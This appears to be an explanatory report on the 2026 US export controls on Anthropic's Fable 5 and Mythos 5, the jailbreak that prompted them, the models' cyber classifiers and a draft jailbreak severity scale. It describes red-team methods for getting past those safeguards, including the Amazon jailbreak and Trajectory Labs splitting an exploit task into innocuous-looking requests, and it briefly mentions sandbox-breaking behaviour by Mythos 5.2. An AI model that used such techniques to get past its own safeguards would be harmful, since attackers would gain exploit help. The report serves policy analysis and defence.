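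The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. He lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

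Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The government could name every organisation that would use it, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5. After Lutnick lifted the licence requirement, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

### How export rules can reach a hosted model

Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border. Claude's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and customers abroad send questions and receive answers over the internet. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

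The Commerce Department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. These rules cover physical goods, software and "technology", which broadly means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Emailing a controlled design can therefore count as an export.

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows controlled blueprints to a French colleague has exported them to France. The rule does not treat lawful permanent residents as foreign. Blocking internet connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough for Anthropic to comply, and it had to consider its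 own employees as well as its customers.

BIS normally controls a product by adding it to a public list. It can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was broader than any before it because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

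In the 12 June letter, Lutnick required a licence for any transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to a foreign person and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies the two powers he cited:

- **Emerging technology:** the department may place interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security.
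- **Military intelligence:** BIS may require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lutnick did not explain how such users might employ the models, and he gave Anthropic no details of the jailbreak.

### Doubts about the legal basis

The main legal question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt "releases" the model to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the view that it does "a considerable stretch", because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

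The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

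Rozenshtein (2026) gives another argument for the same result in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggesting that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to develop software for cyberattacks. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, and most people use Fable 5 for other things. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

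The department's past positions also weaken its case. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January of that year, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Lawmakers probably would not have needed the bill if BIS already had that power. The military intelligence rule also fits the letter poorly, because the rule concerns particular countries, while the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

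On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

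Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have had no controls left to block. Another developer that received such a letter would face the same legal uncertainty, and would probably also obey first because of the criminal penalties.

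### What the Amazon report showed

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, the Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The company's first statement, on 12 June, had made the researchers' report sound less serious. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a program's code and fix any flaws, and did not mention the exploit.

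Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any capability shown in the report.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with their findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, the letter described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting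 vulnerabilities. Anthropic, by contrast, says Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model.

The government described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a second-hand summary of news reporting, quotes a White House official as saying that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". This is weak evidence for such a serious claim, and the officials did not describe any attack that only Fable 5 could have produced.

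Anthropic and the administration disagreed partly about what to compare. Anthropic compared the answers Amazon had obtained with those other models could give. The administration was more concerned with the abilities of the model behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the jailbreak could be alarming even if the vulnerabilities in the report were minor, because the same technique might also unlock more dangerous abilities.

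Anthropic replied that the technique had only reached requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic has the better evidence about the contents of the report. Others can repeat its comparison on already available models, and at least one outside specialist who read the report agreed with its assessment. Whether the technique could have been developed into something worse is less certain, because Anthropic had an interest in concluding that it couldn't and nobody could have established this in a single afternoon.

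The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had chosen the partners who used that version, and its safeguards were already looser, so they had less need of a jailbreak. Officials may have worried about the partners' foreign employees or about theft, but they did not publicly explain why they included Mythos 5.

Anthropic's manner seems to have mattered too. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had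 done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to CAISI.

### The retrained classifier and its cost

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%. The two figures are compatible, but Anthropic's is the safer one to use. An attacker who tried the technique 1,000 times would get through about ten times at 99% and once at 99.9%.

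The figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about. A classifier trained to recognise a particular attack ought to do well against that attack, and the result doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a new one. Anthropic did not publish how many prompts it tested or say whether the testers had tried to adapt the technique to the new classifier.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only public source for this assessment and had an obvious interest in repeating it. If its report is accurate, CAISI thought highly of the same safeguards that its parent department had considered inadequate on 12 June. A one-page summary from CAISI could clarify whether its researchers held that view before the order, or whether anyone had asked them.

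The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it does, users receive a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic promised to reduce these false positives but did not say how much they had increased. Those affected include people who protect software, some of whom had already complained that Fable 5 blocked ordinary defensive work.

In Anthropic's tests, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was among those that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit. Someone who repeats Amazon's prompts might therefore still get a similar result. The classifier is mainly useful if the technique could have led to something beyond Opus 4.8's abilities, and Anthropic maintains that it did not.

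### The 30 June settlement

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement and listed three commitments by Anthropic. The company would proactively detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, notes that the detailed terms are not public. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

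On the same day, Anthropic published four commitments of its own, which are more specific but contain few numbers.

| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | Can it be measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Government testers receive important new models and their safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them | Yes, by the number of days before release, but Anthropic set no minimum |
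| Rapid sharing of jailbreak findings | Anthropic notifies officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and lets them test the new safeguards it builds in response | Partly, by the time from discovery to notice, but Anthropic set no deadline and did not define "significant" |
| Joint research | Anthropic provides dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing | Yes, by staff and computing hours, but Anthropic promised no amounts |
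| Common industry standard | Anthropic works with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation | Partly, since the public can see whether a standard exists and who adopts it, but Anthropic set no date |

Early access is the easiest of these promises to check, provided Anthropic or CAISI publishes the date testers received a model and its safeguards. However, the promise covers only models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic did not say who decides which models qualify.

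Prompt sharing matters most in an emergency like the one on 12 June, but it is harder for outsiders to observe. Officials would know when they received a warning, but not when Anthropic first understood the problem. A record of both dates would show whether the company was prompt. Anthropic also promised to share its misuse reports with officials before publishing them, and to join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities created by Executive Order 14409.

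The promise of research resources could mean a few engineers or a large programme. There is more public evidence so far of work on an industry standard. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic has published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks and started a HackerOne programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic wrote the draft with its partners, and its competitors have not yet accepted it as a standard.

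Anthropic acknowledges that some of this continues its earlier work with CAISI. The larger change is that the government can now punish Anthropic for failing to cooperate. The published descriptions of the testing agreements mention no penalty, but under the June letter, Anthropic could have a product taken off the market if it breaks a commitment.

That gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep its promises, but vague promises leave the Commerce Department free to decide what counts as breaking them. On 2 September, Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Nobody outside the negotiations can check that claim, because neither side has published everything he asked for.

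### Acting fast without settled rules

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for a quick order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials concluded that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and an effective jailbreak could spread among them within hours. A needless suspension is easier to reverse than a successful attack, and the same reasoning supports precautionary safeguards in biology.

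Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its 12 June statement, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for a similar power, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Urgency explains the order of 12 June better than it explains the 18 days that followed. Anthropic found on the first day that GPT-5.5 could produce similar results, and government specialists could probably have checked this within a few days. They would have needed longer to test whether the technique could do more, but they could have told Anthropic and the public what they were looking for.

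An export order was also poorly suited to preventing misuse of the jailbreak, because it restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British security researcher in Boston lost access to the model. The order protected against domestic attackers only because Anthropic couldn't carry it out as written.

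Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said the administration's record showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Five senators made a similar complaint on 3 August in *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, arguing that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will remain available may choose a Chinese one instead. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but a business that had built a product on Fable 5 would have had good reason to look for a second supplier.

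The senators agreed that the government must be able to act quickly on real risks. They asked how a company would receive notice, submit technical evidence and appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. Kessler had told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

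The lack of a public standard also made it harder to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, since Amazon had raised a real concern and the controls ended fairly quickly, but officials did not apply the order to any other developer.

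A law could allow an emergency suspension that expires after, say, ten days unless the department shows its evidence to the developer and an independent reviewer. Under such a law, officials could still have acted on 12 June but would have had to justify keeping Fable 5 offline well before the end of the month. For longer restrictions, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on the technical features that concern it, so other developers would know before a launch whether the control was likely to cover their models.

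## How Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards decide what to block

When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity requests that its classifiers should block, along with a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The list sorts requests into four categories, mainly by whether an answer would help attackers or defenders more. But the classifiers have to recognise these categories from text alone, and defenders have complained since the launch that they block ordinary security work.

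### The four categories

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water system, hiding an attack from antivirus software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Block all of it on Fable 5 |
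| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it |

Prohibited requests are overtly criminal, could do very great harm, or help attackers far more than defenders. Some of them also have legitimate uses. Security teams regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network to test their own defences, but Anthropic prohibits both because they are common in real attacks and can do a lot of damage.

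Security professionals make high-risk requests as part of their daily work. These requests are legitimate only with permission, which a classifier can't verify by reading a conversation. Anthropic therefore planned to block them on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit them to "known good actors". Its verification scheme of October 2026 now lets approved testing firms develop exploits. The classifiers should block both of the top two categories for ordinary users of Fable 5, so the border between them makes no difference to those users.

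Low-risk work tends to be defensive. Listing the services a company's server offers to the internet is low-risk, while guessing passwords to get into one of them is high-risk. Some targets are sensitive enough to move a request up a category. Security assessments of industrial control systems, payment systems and the core of telephone networks count as high-risk.

Benign work has almost no potential for abuse, but it can resemble more harmful work. Reverse-engineering malware is benign, for example, while debugging it is prohibited, but a user doing either could start with the same file and ask why it crashes. The classifier has to use the rest of the conversation to distinguish a user who wants to stop the malware from one who wants to fix it.

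The four categories exclude cheating in games, the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, and scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers cover some of these activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

### When finding a flaw counts as dangerous

Vulnerability finding is hard to classify as acceptable or harmful because defenders also have to find flaws before they can fix them. In July, Anthropic divided it by difficulty, and Fable 5's classifiers were to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models could not easily find.

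Suppose several public models can find a flaw in a hospital's booking system. An attacker can use any of them, so a refusal from Fable 5 protects nobody, while an answer might help the hospital fix the flaw. If only Fable 5 can find it, a refusal keeps the flaw from attackers but also from the hospital. Anthropic is stricter about exploits because attackers can sometimes build one from a public vulnerability report or a security update, and a model that did this automatically would save them much of the work.

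The July rule is difficult to apply because the classifier has only the request to go on, and nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. Anthropic adopted a simpler rule for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. According to its system card, anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, but the classifiers block searches of compiled programs, which attackers without the source code are more likely to request.

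A classifier can usually detect whether a user has supplied source code, so this distinction is easier to enforce. But it can still allow attackers, who can read open-source code as easily as anyone else, and block legitimate users, such as a hospital checking software it bought from a supplier when it has only the compiled version.

Anthropic's tests gave it some reason to think the change would add little risk. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials on open-source projects, and the weaker Claude Opus 5 found one in 79.4%. Opus 5 was already available to the public and allowed searches of source code. The models differed more on exploits, where Mythos 5.1 achieved the top score on 17 targets and Opus 5 on four.

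That reasoning may not hold for the next version. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The July rule was supposed to keep those bugs out of public reach. If Fable 5.2 still allows searches of source code, ordinary users can probably find some of them.

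### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. These requests fall within a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

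An invented example shows what a wider margin costs. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 950 (95%) | 50 | 4,995 (0.5%) |
| Wide margin | 990 (99%) | 10 | 29,970 (3%) |

The wide setting blocks 40 more harmful requests than the narrow one, but it also blocks 24,975 more harmless ones, or about 624 for each additional harmful request. Roughly one in six blocked requests is harmful under the narrow setting, compared with about one in 31 under the wide one.

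Whether stopping the 40 requests justifies the 24,975 interruptions depends on what those requests would have led to. A working attack on a power grid would do far more harm than the interruptions, but if all 40 requests were for scans that any free tool can perform, blocking them prevented far too little harm to justify interrupting so much other work.

The margin also affects how Anthropic judges jailbreaks. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets past the classifier but reaches only the margin, producing an answer the company would have preferred to allow anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a single dangerous behaviour, unlike a universal one. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor. A wide margin makes it harder for an attacker to reach anything dangerous, but only if Anthropic is right that the requests in the margin are harmless.

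Anthropic again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyber work. But the company reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, because it had also made its classifiers more accurate and stopped blocking searches of source code. The safeguards of Opus 5, a less capable model, still interrupt users less often than Fable 5.1's.

### The fallback model and the other layers

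On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked cybersecurity request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice about the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers may then block the conversation again, because it still contains the original request.

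The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A programmer could therefore trigger a block just by opening a document that quotes attack code. Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops.

Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks before an answer begins. It does charge for requests blocked at that stage in biology and two other areas, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and says its false-positive rates are lowest in those areas. This implies that its cyber classifiers wrongly flag harmless requests more often than its biology classifiers do.

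The fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired consistently across all its cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. The safeguards are meant to keep the public from getting more help with attacks than Opus 4.8, the older model, provides. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

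The classifiers work in two stages, much like the biology classifiers. Anthropic trained them mainly on long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because these would allow large-scale abuse. The company also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, controls who has access, and analyses past use for signs of misuse.

That last layer depends on stored conversations, which some businesses do not want Anthropic to keep. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and, by default, has the customer do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, so Anthropic is probably less able to detect misuse by them after the fact.

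Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to look for ways through the whole system. Its testers spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities, but they never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split the job into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as a repair and a test to confirm that it works, without revealing the target. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical parts.

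Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well unaided, but does not present this as a test result. If so, Fable 5.1 contributed little. The method still exposes a weakness that a wider margin would not easily fix, because each request was the kind defenders make every day.

Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information for only two, both dual-use.

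### What defenders complained about

Complaints began at the launch in June. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that the model rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, although secure coding is one of the first examples in Anthropic's benign category.

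Anthropic said at launch that the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took this figure for a false-positive rate and reported far more blocks in testing, often after routine terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a published vulnerability.

The two accounts can both be true because the 5% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security. If 4% of sessions concerned security, the safeguards could interrupt every one of them and Anthropic's figure would still be correct. The figure also counts blocks of harmful requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

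The classifiers also affected programmers outside security. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in June because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, it fell back to Opus 4.8 100% of the time. After the model returned in July with a stricter classifier, many users thought it had become less intelligent. According to a developer's blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside tester found within a day that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

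Anthropic has since published a comparison that helps measure this effect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The blog post attributes the 5.1-point gap to the effect of cyber safeguards on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two versions have identical weights, so the safeguards are the most likely cause, although chance may account for part of the gap.

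Anthropic said in September that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the reduction as an answer to a major criticism from developers. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allowed searches of source code, rather than from a more accurate classifier.

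In early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1, and about 55% fewer blocks overall. The company says the safeguards are equally robust, and they still block penetration testing and exploit writing. If this 60% reduction and the earlier one applied to the same kind of use, about 16% of the original cyber blocks would remain (0.4 × 0.4). This is only a rough guide, because the earlier figure covers Claude Code and the newer one also covers two other products.

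The reductions are large enough that many programmers have probably noticed them. The effect on security professionals is less clear, because Anthropic does not seem to have published a separate rate for them. On its help page in September, the company still told people doing routine cybersecurity tasks to "expect high fallback rates".

### A draft scale for jailbreaks

Security teams already rate software flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which helps them decide what to fix first. Jailbreaks have no equivalent. Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners and called it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has four axes:

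- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Assessors add the four scores, and the total gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic's examples range from a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials, rated CJS-0, to a publicly shared prompt that unlocks many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

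Capability gain is scored first. If it is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without further assessment, however public or easy the technique is. The quality of the answers also affects the score. If a jailbreak produces ten supposed flaws and only an expert could tell which two are real, it scores lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it if, for instance, a narrow technique has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the technique. This rule prevents a company from calculating an embarrassing score and then arguing it down, but a company that wants a low rating can still get one by scoring the capability gain low at the start.

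### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. Suppose a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been high, because the attacker could have broken into systems around the world that nobody was yet defending against it. A technique that worked only on this flaw would score zero for breadth, but assessors could raise the final level because the discovery was so dangerous.

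If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer, the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model's output hasn't changed, but every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains no capability from the jailbreak.

Under the same rule, the Amazon report that led to Fable 5's withdrawal from June until 1 July appears to rate CJS-0, although this is an inference from the draft, not an official score. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models also found the flaws in the report and reproduced its one exploit demonstration, so on that evidence the capability gain is zero. Since September, anyone has been able to ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code without a jailbreak.

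A government assessor could reach a much higher rating under the same rules, because officials were worried about what else the technique might make the model do. If officials had counted the strongest exploits that the underlying model could write, the capability gain might have been close to the maximum of 4. The draft tells assessors to measure how much capability a technique gives an attacker, but that is hard to know when testers have tried it on only a few tasks.

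The choice of comparison models matters just as much. Two of the three models that Anthropic named as able to find the vulnerabilities, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, have their own safeguards, so an attacker might not get the same answers from them without another jailbreak. Some of the comparison models are also Anthropic's own products. If a company releases a model with looser safeguards, it raises the baseline, and jailbreaks of its stronger models then score lower even though the danger to the public may have grown.

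A rating would be easier to check if it included the date, the comparison models and whether their safeguards were on. CAISI or another independent body could keep the list of comparison models so that companies do not choose the baseline for their own products.

As of early December 2026, no other developer or government seems to have adopted the scale, and Anthropic does not seem to have published a revised version. Anthropic does use the scale itself, and wrote in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. That statement does not rule out a jailbreak at CJS-3, which would still be serious.

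### Models that anyone can download

A classifier protects a model only while the developer, or a partner it trusts, runs both. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier, and no company can then send their requests to a fallback model, notice a suspicious account or install a better classifier after a jailbreak. Training the model to refuse offers some protection, but users can undo it with further training.

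Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving cyberattack material out of its training data. The model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%, according to an October report in The Next Web. Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November.

The model therefore kept most of its measured hacking ability. A model can probably infer much about attacking software from training material on writing software, which no developer would remove. Someone with enough computing power could also train the published model on the missing material. Leaving out training data also weakens the model for both defenders and attackers, whereas Anthropic can loosen a classifier for a vetted hospital or testing firm.

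Kimi K3.1 Pro also changes the baseline for hosted models. Under the draft scale, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks only what a freely available model can already do provides no capability gain. As open-weight models improve, more jailbreaks will rate only CJS-0, and Anthropic will have less reason to block the same requests on its own models.

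## The June 2026 executive order, its unpublished framework and GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models early, and states that it creates no licensing requirement. By the end of the month, his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Officials finished the detailed rules for the review by 1 August but have not published them. Outsiders therefore have to judge how voluntary the review is from the order's text, a few leaks and what happened to particular models.

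### The review on paper

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the review. A new model would go through it in roughly this order:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model, which may still be in development, is a "covered frontier model".
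2. Officials measure the model's advanced cyber capabilities with a classified set of tests and compare the result with a threshold. The NSA director has the final say on that threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

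Every step is optional for the developer, and the order sets no penalty for skipping one.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, though many news reports describe them as a period before public release. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for two months before the public got a model of the same class, so under a similar schedule officials could begin testing three months before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that gave officials two days would still comply with the order.

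The tests are probably secret for much the same reason as CAISI's questions about weapons. A realistic hacking test could reveal flaws that American agencies know about, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. Because of the secrecy, a company also can't work out for itself whether a model it is training will be covered.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision. The order never mentions CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has input into the review's design but is not among the officials the NSA director must consult about the threshold.

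The NSA knows far more about hacking than a standards office does, but it may also want to use the models it assesses. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Because the tests measure only cyber capability, a model could be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold. This might happen with a specialised life science model that is poor at hacking. For biology, the government still relies on CAISI's testing agreements, and developers set their own thresholds.

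### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The order also covers what happens after a model finds a vulnerability. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse by 2 July with the NSA, other agencies and any companies willing to join. The clearinghouse should keep different teams from scanning the same software at once, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which repairs are most urgent, and help distribute repairs.

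The clearinghouse could ease the backlog of unrepaired flaws in open-source software, but it can't do much about a shortage of people to write and check repairs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing money and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

Under another provision, officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Organisations this small were unlikely to be among the first partners in Project Glasswing, because Anthropic alone chose those partners.

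### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

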